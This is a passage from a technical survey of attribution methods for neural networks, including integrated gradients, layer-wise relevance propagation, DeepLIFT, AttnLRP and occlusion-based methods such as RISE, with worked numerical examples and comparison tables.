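The 2017 paper also made a stronger claim in two parts, both of which turned out to be wrong as stated. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. A path method integrates gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, which need not be straight. The second was that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

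Lerma and Lucas found a counterexample to the second part. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values at both ends of the path. They constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others, so it never violates the axiom. They admit the path is artificial and see no reason to use it instead of a straight line.

The first part relied on a 2004 theorem about cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that it assumes costs never fall when demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as a feature increases, and attributions can be negative. Without these assumptions, the axioms also allow paths that double back.

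For example, let f = x₁x₂ and take a path from (0, 0) that goes once counterclockwise around the unit square, then to (1, 0), and then up to (1, 1). The scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output in the square. No average over paths that move each feature in only one direction could give this result.

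Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from the baseline toward the input. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over one-directional paths, and the result extends to ReLU networks under technical conditions. This class includes both integrated gradients and the Shapley value, so we need further conditions to single out integrated gradients.

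Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give several sets of conditions that do so. Among methods that use a single one-directional path, symmetry and indifference to units are enough. Indifference to units means, for example, that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius does not change its score. Another set drops the restriction to a single path and adds proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, each gets credit in proportion to its value, as in the reservoir example. A third set requires that if one feature has a smaller gradient than another everywhere between the baseline and the input, it gets no more credit per unit of displacement than the other.

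The fourth set starts from products of powers, such as x₁³x₂ with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, so at (1, 1) x₁ gets three quarters and x₂ one quarter, whereas the Shapley value gives them half each. Integrated gradients is again the only method that satisfies both the proportional division and a continuity condition.

These results are sound, but they justify the method only to someone who wants the extra conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best method is unlikely, since economists have proved that no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property. Whether an axiom is reasonable can also depend on the data. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) suggest in *Attribution in Scale and Space* that symmetry makes sense only for inputs without a geometry, because it ignores where two pixels are in the image.

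Axioms are most useful for ruling out methods. If a method gives different scores to two networks that compute the same function, the difference cannot be due to how the networks behave. But satisfying an axiom does not make a score informative. For example, a rule that assigns the entire difference in output to the first feature would satisfy completeness. Integrated gradients satisfies all the axioms above, yet it gives x₁ a score of 6 in the two-unit network, where setting x₁ to zero raises the output by 1. For some questions about a model's behavior, methods that are complete and linear provably can do no better than guessing.

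### The choice of baseline

None of the axioms determines the baseline, and this is the method's main weakness. In the two-unit network at (2, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives scores of (6, −2), but the baseline (0, 1) gives (−1, 0).

The formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a feature with the same value in both always scores zero. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero even if they make up a blackbird or the dark parts of a killer whale. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading and the baseline are both 0, blood sugar scores zero, although such a reading would be fatal.

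A feature that equals its baseline value gets no credit. This is partly intended, since the baseline is meant to represent a missing feature, but a black pixel or a reading of zero may carry information. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no signal in it. A low score alone is not enough, because one can alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect it.

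Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives for images:

| Baseline | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| One color everywhere | Gives zero to pixels of that color |
| The valid image farthest from the input | Contains a lot of information about the input |
| A blurred copy of the input | Favors pixels that differ from their neighbors |
| Random pixels | Gives almost nothing to pixels that happen to match |
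| An average over training images | Needs more samples for the same accuracy |

A random baseline can also add patterns that are not in the photograph. Xu and colleagues show a starfish heatmap with spurious marks outside the relevant area, which they attribute to this effect. Averaging over many random baselines reduces the problem but takes more computation.

The last row of the table is expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues. It repeatedly draws a training example x′ as the baseline and a random position α between 0 and 1, computes (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at that position on the line from x′ to x, and averages the results. The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. If the two-unit network had only two training examples, (0, 0) and (0, 1), the scores at (2, 1) would be (2.5, −1), the average of (6, −2) and (−1, 0). Their sum is 1.5, which is the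 output of 4 minus the average baseline output of 2.5.

Sturmfels and colleagues tested expected gradients on a network that classified handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy. They had changed the brightness of the top left corner of each image to encode the correct digit. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing it confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. A simple edge detector outlined the digit instead, which looks like a better explanation but does not reflect what the network had learned.

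On photographs the results are less clear. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how fast the output fell. Training images, random pixels and the blurred baseline all did well, and the blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The test depends on how a missing pixel is defined, so it may favor a baseline that uses the same definition. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

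### Paths other than the straight line

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, traced some of the speckle in heatmaps to the straight path from the baseline to the input. In one of their examples, the output hardly changed over the last 70 percent of the path, but the gradients there were still large. Gradients that did not affect the output tended to point in similar directions from one step to the next, so they did not cancel out along the path as they ideally would, and irrelevant pixels accumulated credit.

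Guided IG chooses its path as it goes. At each step, it moves only the 10 percent with the smallest gradients among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values. It satisfies completeness, dummy and implementation invariance, but not linearity in general, because the path depends on the model and a sum of two models can follow a different path from either of them.

Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the pixels people had marked as the object from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one image classifier, Guided IG raised the result from 0.655 to 0.712. On retina photographs, it lowered the result from 0.833 to 0.619, but forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised it to 0.863.

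Agreement with human markings does not show that the network used the marked pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore ran a second test that showed the network only the highlighted regions and measured how quickly its confidence recovered. For the same image classifier, Guided IG with 20 return points scored 0.546, compared with 0.499 for the straight-line path. Grad-CAM scored 0.739, so Guided IG closed only about a fifth of the gap between the straight-line path and Grad-CAM.

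Blur IG, by Xu and colleagues, starts from a completely blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. The analyst no longer has to choose a baseline color, and blurring destroys edges and textures without creating new ones. The method also shows how much detail the network needed. A classifier recognized a steel arch bridge while the image was still quite blurred, but recognized a Maltese dog only when the image was nearly sharp.

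In another example, a classifier correctly identified a container as eggnog. Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while Grad-CAM and integrated gradients with a random baseline highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues found that the model classified similar containers without the packaging label as "water jug", which supports Blur IG's attribution. However, Blur IG multiplies the gradient at each step by the response of an edge-detecting filter, which biases it against the middle of large, uniform areas. The middle gets little credit until the blur is wide enough to reach an edge.

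### Text

A point between a black image and a photograph is a darker version of the photograph. A language model's inputs are embeddings, and each token has only one. If the embedding of "good" is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), the halfway point is (1, 0.5), which corresponds to no word. The model was not trained on such points, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it processes real text. The completeness gap does not reveal this problem, because the scores add up correctly whether or not the intermediate points correspond to real inputs.

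Sundararajan and colleagues used the zero embedding as their baseline for text. They acknowledge that it is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a complete lack of importance. For a network that classified questions by answer type, the scores highlighted "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer. The scores also showed that the network wrongly associated the name "charles" with yes-or-no questions. In a translation system, most of the attribution for the German output word "und" went to the English input word "and".

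These results are plausible, but they do not establish that the gradients between embeddings are reliable. Researchers have also proposed paths that pass close to the embeddings of real words, and paths that change one word at a time. Both keep the inputs closer to real text, but most points on these paths still do not correspond to any word. A better baseline does not solve this either. In models trained to fill in masked tokens, the mask embedding is a meaningful baseline, but a point halfway between it and a word's embedding does not correspond to any token.

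## How can credit be passed backward layer by layer?

Integrated gradients treats the network as a single function and needs gradients at many points between the baseline and the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs the network once, on the actual input, and then divides the output score backward through the layers. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the target score. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed it, until all of it reaches the input features. The relevances in every layer must add up to the same total, a requirement called conservation.

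A rule can satisfy conservation and still assign credit badly, as Bach and colleagues point out. In the linear model f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (2, 1), the features contribute 6 and −2 to an output of 4. A rule that divides the 4 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives the features 3 and 1. These add up to 4, but x₂ receives positive credit even though it lowered the output.

### The basic rule

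The basic rule keeps the signs. Let zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ be what input i contributes to unit j, that is, its value times the weight, and let zⱼ be the sum of these contributions. Unit j, with relevance Rⱼ, passes to input i the amount

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ,

and the relevance of input i is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds. The following network is small enough to work through by hand:

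h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

f = 2h₁ − h₂

At the input (1, 2), the hidden units are 3 and 1, and the output is 5.

1. The output's relevance is 5. The hidden units contributed 6 and −1, which add up to 5, so their relevances are 6 and −1.
2. h₁ received 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂. Its relevance of 6 splits into 2 and 4.
3. h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, for a total of 1. Its relevance of −1 splits into −2 and 1.
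4. x₁ ends up with 2 − 2 = 0, and x₂ with 4 + 1 = 5.

In step 3, x₂ receives positive credit because it reduced the activation of a unit that lowers the output. x₁ receives zero credit because two effects cancel, but it still affects the output. Setting x₁ to zero switches h₂ off and lowers the output from 5 to 4.

Each backward step multiplies the scores by a matrix of shares, so the whole method is a product of matrices applied to the output. Deng and colleagues use this form to group LRP with several related methods, which differ only in how they set the matrix entries. If a unit has a bias, the bias counts as another input and receives its own share, so the features' scores add up to the output minus the total assigned to the biases.

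A feature with the value zero contributes nothing, so it receives no credit. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) presents this as an advantage over plain gradients, since a pattern should count as relevant only if it is present in the image and the classifier reacts to it. But black pixels then get no credit even when they are informative, as with gradient times input.

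### When LRP is the same as gradient times input

The gradient of the example network at (1, 2) is (0, 2.5), so gradient times input also gives (0, 5). Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. To see why, suppose the relevance of a hidden unit equals its value hⱼ times the output's gradient gⱼ with respect to it. Input i receives the share zᵢⱼ/zⱼ of hⱼgⱼ. If the unit is on, hⱼ equals zⱼ, so they cancel, leaving xᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ. Summing over the units gives xᵢ times the gradient with respect to xᵢ, so the same relation holds at each layer down to the features.

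The proof holds for networks with biases. Without biases, the scores also add up to the full output, and DeepLIFT, described below, gives the same scores if its baseline is zero.

The basic rule therefore has the weaknesses of gradient times input. For the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU is off and the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias, so x gets zero relevance.

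With other activation functions, the two methods differ because LRP multiplies by the ratio of a unit's output to its input sum, while backpropagation multiplies by the slope. The sigmoid function outputs 0.5 at an input of 0, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with such functions because the scores were concentrated on a few features.

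LRP can also work where there is no useful gradient. Bach and colleagues applied it to image classifiers that ranked small image patches discontinuously and were not neural networks. Blue sky appeared to count toward "airplane", and some wood and plaster textures toward "cat", probably because they resemble fur. In later work, LRP heatmaps showed that a classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag.

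### The epsilon and gamma rules

The basic rule is unstable when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives 1 and −0.99, and has a relevance of 0.5. The sum is 0.01, so the rule passes back 50 and −49.5. The epsilon rule adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ.

With ε = 0.1, the same unit passes back about 4.5 and −4.5. But ε absorbs some relevance, so the total shrinks. A larger ε also works as a filter, because units with weak or conflicting inputs lose the largest share of their relevance. In the example network with ε = 1, h₁ passes on three quarters of its relevance and h₂ only half.

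The gamma rule is for noise. In deep networks, large positive and negative contributions often cancel, and small changes to the input can alter how they do so. The rule gives extra weight to the contributions that agree with the sign of the unit's sum. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, write it for a unit with a positive sum as

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ,

where z⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As γ grows, the negative contributions disappear from the result.

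| Rule, applied to both layers | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Gamma, very large γ | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5 |

Bach and colleagues proposed a related rule, alpha-beta, which divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions and lets the analyst set the weight of each group. Analysts often combine rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the final classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

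All the gamma results in the table conserve relevance, so conservation cannot decide between them.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also passes credit backward, but it divides up the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at a baseline. Its rescale rule runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records how much each unit's sum and value change. On the way back, it replaces the activation function's slope at the input with the slope between the two points, which is the change in value divided by the change in sum.

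This solves the saturation example. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the sum 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the slope is 0.5, whereas the ReLU's gradient at x = 2 is 0. Multiplying the slope by the two weights of −1 and the change in x of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the whole increase in the network's output.

For the two-layer network, the baseline (0, 1) gives an output of 2. The slope for h₁ is 1. The sum entering h₂ rises from −0.5 to 1 while h₂ rises from 0 to 1, so the slope for h₂ is 2/3. The scores are 2/3 for x₁ and 7/3 for x₂, which add up to 3, the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

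Integrated gradients also gives exactly these scores. With one hidden layer, each sum changes at a constant rate along the straight path, so the slope between the endpoints equals the average gradient. This does not hold in general for deeper networks, but Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well, especially for simple models. DeepLIFT needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

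The approximation failed in recurrent networks that multiply one hidden value by another. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) rises from 0 at a zero baseline to 1 at (2, 1), but applying the slopes as described gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2.

### The objection from implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because slopes over a finite distance, unlike gradients, do not generally obey the chain rule. The following two networks have the same output for every input:

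A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, the outputs of A and B both rise from 0 to 1. In A, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, so its slope is 1/2, which reduces the scores of both features. In B, only the inner ReLU applied to x₁ has a slope below 1, so only the score of x₁ is reduced.

| Method | Network A | Network B |
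|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| LRP, basic rule | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

The last row counts partly in LRP's favor. In ReLU networks the basic rule is gradient times input, so it inherits the gradient's invariance as long as the biases' shares (here −1) are not redistributed. The gamma rule lacks this invariance. If one network computes x₁ + x₂ directly and another computes it as (2x₁ + x₂) − x₁, then at the input (1, 1) a very large γ gives attributions of (1, 1) for the first network and about (1.3, 0.7) for the second.

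Another answer is to convert networks to a standard form before applying the rules. For instance, batch normalization rescales each channel by constants once training is over, and merging it into the preceding convolution removes one source of arbitrary differences. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits this "canonization" with solving the problem for batch normalization. However, canonization would not make A and B identical.

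One could also reject the axiom. Two networks that reach the same output by different steps have different hidden units, so explanations of those steps should differ. This is a good defense of the relevances of hidden units, but a weaker one of the feature scores, which most readers will take to describe how the output depends on the input.

### What transformers add

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at each token position. Attention compares the query at position j with the key at every position i, which gives a logit for each pair. A softmax turns the logits into weights Aⱼᵢ that add up to 1, and the output at position j is the weighted sum of the values, Oⱼ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢ.

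This causes three difficulties for LRP:

- **Products.** The weights and the values both depend on the input. If the epsilon rule treats each in turn as the fixed weights of a linear layer, both receive the full relevance and the total doubles.
- **Softmax.** Raising one logit lowers the weights of all the other positions, and a logit of zero still produces a positive weight.
- **Normalization.** Transformers repeatedly divide a vector by a measure of its own size. Doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, so gradient times input assigns almost nothing to it.

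Early versions of LRP for transformers avoided some of these steps. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), they used LRP rules only in the attention blocks and left out the activation functions in the layers between them. CP-LRP, proposed by Ali and colleagues in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. This conserves relevance but gives none to the queries and keys, which determine where the model attends.

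### The AttnLRP rules

Achtibat and colleagues derived a rule for each operation, mostly by approximating it with a linear function:

1. Linear layers use the epsilon rule.
2. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance back unchanged.
3. A product gives each factor an equal share. In attention, the epsilon rule first divides the relevance among the terms AⱼᵢVᵢ, and each term then gives half to the weight and half to the value.
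4. A softmax with logits xᵢ and outputs sᵢ gives logit i the relevance xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).
5. Normalization passes relevance back unchanged, as if the divisor were a constant.

Suppose a position attends to two tokens with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the tokens' values are the single numbers 4 and −4. The output is 3 − 1 = 2. If its relevance is also 2, the two terms receive relevances of 3 and −1. Each term's relevance is then split equally between its weight and its value, so both factors receive 1.5 in the first term and −0.5 in the second.

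The logits log 3 ≈ 1.1 and 0 produce these weights. The weights' total relevance is 1, so the first logit receives 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75) ≈ 0.82 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.18 stays at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues consider this correct, because a softmax over N logits outputs 1/N even when every logit is zero, much as a bias would. The product rule then splits each logit's relevance equally between query and key.

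Earlier rules that forced the softmax to conserve relevance could assign relevance to a logit of zero, and the next backward step then divided by a number close to zero. On a question about Mount Everest, these rules produced scores as large as about ±10¹⁵, while scores from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP assigned the most relevance to the token with the correct height, while CP-LRP assigned a lot to the start-of-text token.

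Achtibat and colleagues also compared methods by removing tokens or pixels in order of relevance. They scored each method by the area between the curve for removing the least relevant features first and the curve for removing the most relevant first, with a larger area being better.

| Method | Predicting the next word (Wikipedia) | Classifying film reviews | Classifying photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
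| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 6.19 |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 1.72 | 2.53 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 9.79 | 1.61 | 2.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

For photographs, most of the advantage came from the gamma rule rather than the new attention rules. AttnLRP used the gamma rule there, and adding it to CP-LRP raised that method's result from 2.53 to 6.06. The researchers had to tune γ to the model and data, and chose the settings using the same kind of removal test. The integrated gradients baseline used only 20 steps, the minimum its inventors recommend.

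The new rules helped most in models with many products. Mixtral, a language model, multiplies hidden values in its feed-forward layers and uses a softmax to choose which parts of the network process each token. On questions about a text, CP-LRP ranked a token of the correct answer highest in 50 percent of cases. Adding AttnLRP's rules for attention raised this to 70 percent, then adding its rules for the feed-forward products raised it to 78, and adding its rules for the routing softmax raised it to 96. In Flan-T5, which has only standard attention and feed-forward layers, the rate rose from about 90 to 94 percent.

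The backward pass yields relevances for hidden units without extra computation. Achtibat and colleagues used them to find a unit in a small language model that responded to text about cold places and contributed to the answer "Arctic" for where ice bears live. When they switched it off and amplified a unit related to sweets, the model's answer changed to a candy store. This change in output is stronger evidence for the relevances than a heatmap could provide.

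### Disputes and refinements since AttnLRP

You et al. showed in October 2025 that AttnLRP's product rule breaks implementation invariance. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ receives half of the output and the other two inputs receive a quarter each, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), the scores are (12, 6, 6).

The same happens in attention without a softmax, where the network can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. You et al. built two such classifiers for handwritten digits with the same weights. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79, while those of integrated gradients matched perfectly. But integrated gradients' scores did not agree well with the effects of removing one pixel at a time. Their correlation was −0.37, compared with about 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP.

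You et al. also questioned the softmax rule. They tested BERT, an older language model, on film reviews. On short reviews, scores from CP-LRP, which skips the softmax, had a correlation of 0.52 with the effects of removing single tokens, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. They suggest that when many logits are large but similar, the attention weights look flat and a linear approximation misses how much removing a token would change them.

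These results conflict less with those of Achtibat and colleagues than they seem to. BERT lacks the extra products and routing that gave AttnLRP its largest gains. When inputs were removed in order of relevance, a test similar to theirs, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on short reviews and CP-LRP on long ones. Removing single features is also an imperfect standard. In the x₁x₂x₃ example, each removal lowers the output by 24, so the three effects add up to 72, and no method that conserves relevance can reproduce them.

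You et al. propose extending canonization to whole attention blocks but have not built such a method. It could help in cases like the small example, where a rule that treats x₁x₂x₃ as one product of three factors gives each factor 8, regardless of the order of multiplication.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the transformer versions of LRP don't assign attribution to position, the information about where each token is in the text. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts LRP to Mamba models, an alternative to transformers for long sequences, using conservation as a guide. DeltaTrace applies DeepLIFT's comparison with a baseline to language models.

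Researchers have also made LRP easier to apply to new architectures. DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), works on the record of elementary operations that software keeps for computing gradients, so it does not depend on a particular model design. It can postpone dividing an operation's credit among its inputs until later in the backward pass.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP more simply, as the input times a gradient with modified rules at the attention, normalization and activation steps. It applies this to a forecasting model and averages the absolute scores over many inputs to estimate how strongly the forecast depends on each variable.

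## What does removing parts of the input show?

The scores from a backward pass depend on the rules for passing credit through each layer. Removal methods need no such rules, and simply give feature i the score

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i).

The difficulties lie in deciding which features to remove together, and what to put in their place.

### Occlusion and leave-one-out

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion to test whether an image classifier relies on the object itself or on its surroundings. They slid a gray square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active channel of the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but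 the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore does not prove that the output depends on it.

Selvaraju and colleagues covered parts of an image with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 pixels the best compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Covering some regions raised the score for "tiger cat", and they suggest this may be because those regions contain evidence for other classes.

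For text, the equivalent is to leave out one word at a time, as Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) did with film reviews in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They scored each word by the relative rise in the loss when it was removed. The loss is L = −log P, where P is the probability of the correct label. If removing a word lowers P from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.693, and the word scores 5.6.

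Because the score is computed for the correct label, a negative value means that the word misled the model. In the favorable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", erasing "skip" reduced the loss by about 83 percent. Many of the most negative scores similarly occurred where the model relied on a word's usual sentiment even though the context reversed it.

### Redundant features and features that need each other

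Leave-one-out fails when two features carry the same evidence. Let each feature be 1 if present and 0 if removed. The function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is a logical OR, which is 1 if at least one feature is present. The function x₁x₂ is a logical AND, which is 1 only if both are present.

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both features | 1 | 1 |
| Output with either one removed | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both removed | 0 | 0 |
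| Leave-one-out scores | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Sum of the scores | 0 | 2 |

For OR, both features score 0 even though the output comes entirely from them. For AND, each feature gets credit for the whole output, so the scores add up to 2. A review that calls a film both "brilliant" and "wonderful" may behave like OR, since either word alone is enough for a positive label.

Li and colleagues found redundancy of another kind in GloVe, a set of ready-made word embeddings with 50 numbers per word. Erasing the 31st number hurt performance far more than erasing any other on almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, the 26th number became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop. The original score correctly showed that the trained network relied on the 31st number, but the task could be learned without it.

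Removing features in groups can expose redundancy, but there are too many groups to try them all. In their survey *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021) therefore describe the main challenge as choosing plausible groups and testing them in a reasonable time. Using a larger gray square is one way to choose a group, but it only helps if the redundant features are next to each other.

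### Random masks

RISE, a method by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, removes many regions at once, at random:

1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid in which each cell is 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid by interpolation to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random position. The result is a mask M with soft edges.
3. Multiply each pixel of the image I by the mask, which turns the removed regions black.
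4. Run the model on the masked image and record the probability of the class.
5. Repeat with N masks, and give each pixel λ the score

S(λ) = 1/(N × E[M]) × Σₖ f(I ⊙ Mₖ) × Mₖ(λ).

Here I ⊙ Mₖ is the image after masking, and E[M] is the average value of a mask, about 0.5. If we ignore the masks' soft edges, the score is the model's average output over the masks that keep the pixel, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

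RISE and leave-one-out give different scores for the two-unit network from the earlier sections. At (2, 1), the network's output is 4 with both features, 6 with x₁ alone, 5 with x₂ alone and 0 with neither. RISE gives x₁ a score of 5, the average of 4 and 6, and x₂ a score of 4.5, the average of 4 and 5. Leave-one-out gives x₁ −1 and x₂ −2, because it only compares the full input with inputs that lack one feature.

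An unused third feature in this network would have a RISE score of 3.75, the average of all four outputs, rather than zero, so only differences between RISE scores are informative. Judged by those differences, RISE handles redundancy better than leave-one-out. In the OR example, both features score 1 and an unused feature scores 0.75. In the AND example, both features score 0.5 and an unused feature scores 0.25.

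The coarse grid reduces the number of possible masks and avoids the erratic outputs that masking single pixels can cause. About 560 trillion grids are still possible. Petsiuk and colleagues sampled 4,000 of them for one classifier and 8,000 for another, so some maps were noisy. By comparison, their occlusion method, which slides a 64-pixel square across the image in steps of 8 pixels, takes 441 runs.

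In one example, a classifier gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep, and RISE traced this to the only black sheep in the flock. Petsiuk and colleagues also blacked out pixels in order of their scores and plotted how the classifier's probability fell. A smaller area under this curve is better. On the classifier for which RISE used 8,000 masks, RISE scored 0.108, Grad-CAM 0.123 and the sliding square 0.142.

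### Learned masks

Instead of averaging over random masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one informative mask. They set up the search in two ways. In the "deletion game", the goal is to destroy the prediction by removing as little as possible, so the search minimizes

λ × (area removed) + f(image with that area removed).

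In the "preservation game", the goal is to keep the prediction while retaining as little as possible, so the search minimizes

λ × (area kept) − f(image with only that area kept).

The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalizes area. The search adjusts the mask by gradient descent, so it needs the network's gradients even though its result describes the effect of removing part of the input.

The two games can have different answers:

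| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest removal that destroys the output | Both features | Either feature |
| Smallest set that keeps the output | Either feature | Both features |

Where either feature will do, the search returns one of two equally good masks and gives no sign that the other exists.

An unconstrained search also tends to exploit quirks of the network. In one case, the mask contained swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp artifacts to the sky instead of removing the pole the network was supposed to recognize. Both masks lowered the score, but neither is much evidence of how the network treats ordinary photographs. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used a coarse mask, penalized abrupt changes in it, and shifted it slightly at random during the search, so that it could not depend on exact pixel positions.

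An analyst can test the resulting masks by editing the image. For a photograph labeled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Hiding the spoon by hand lowered the score more than hiding the jar, and the training photographs for that class appeared to contain more spoons than jars. Another attribution method highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but hiding the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850.

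The choice of λ remains arbitrary, since area and probability have no common unit. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) instead fix the area and look for the mask of that area with the highest output. They then report the smallest area whose output reaches a chosen level, such as the score of the full image. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping only the best 15 percent or so gave a higher score than the whole photograph, and blurring the best 20 percent lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. In principle, no smaller smooth mask reaches the chosen level, but gradient descent may miss one, and they tried only six areas.

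### Searching for the best order of regions

Other methods divide the image into a few dozen regions and put them in order of importance. A greedy search starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that most improves an objective. A common objective for a set of regions S is

f(only S) + 1 − f(everything except S),

which rewards regions that are enough for the prediction and also necessary for it. In both the OR and the AND example, adding either feature first raises this objective from 0 to 1, so it detects redundant features as well as features that need each other.

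Greedy search is slow because it rescores every remaining region after each choice. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) reduces the number of model runs by working in phases. Each phase scores the remaining regions once, accepts the best one and drops any clearly weak ones. It then rechecks only the strongest candidates, in a small window, and leaves the others for the next phase.

The comparison used 5,000 correctly classified photographs per classifier, each divided into 50 regions. The insertion score is the area under the class-probability curve as regions are restored in order of importance, and the deletion score is the area under the curve as regions are removed in that order.

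| Classifier and method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |
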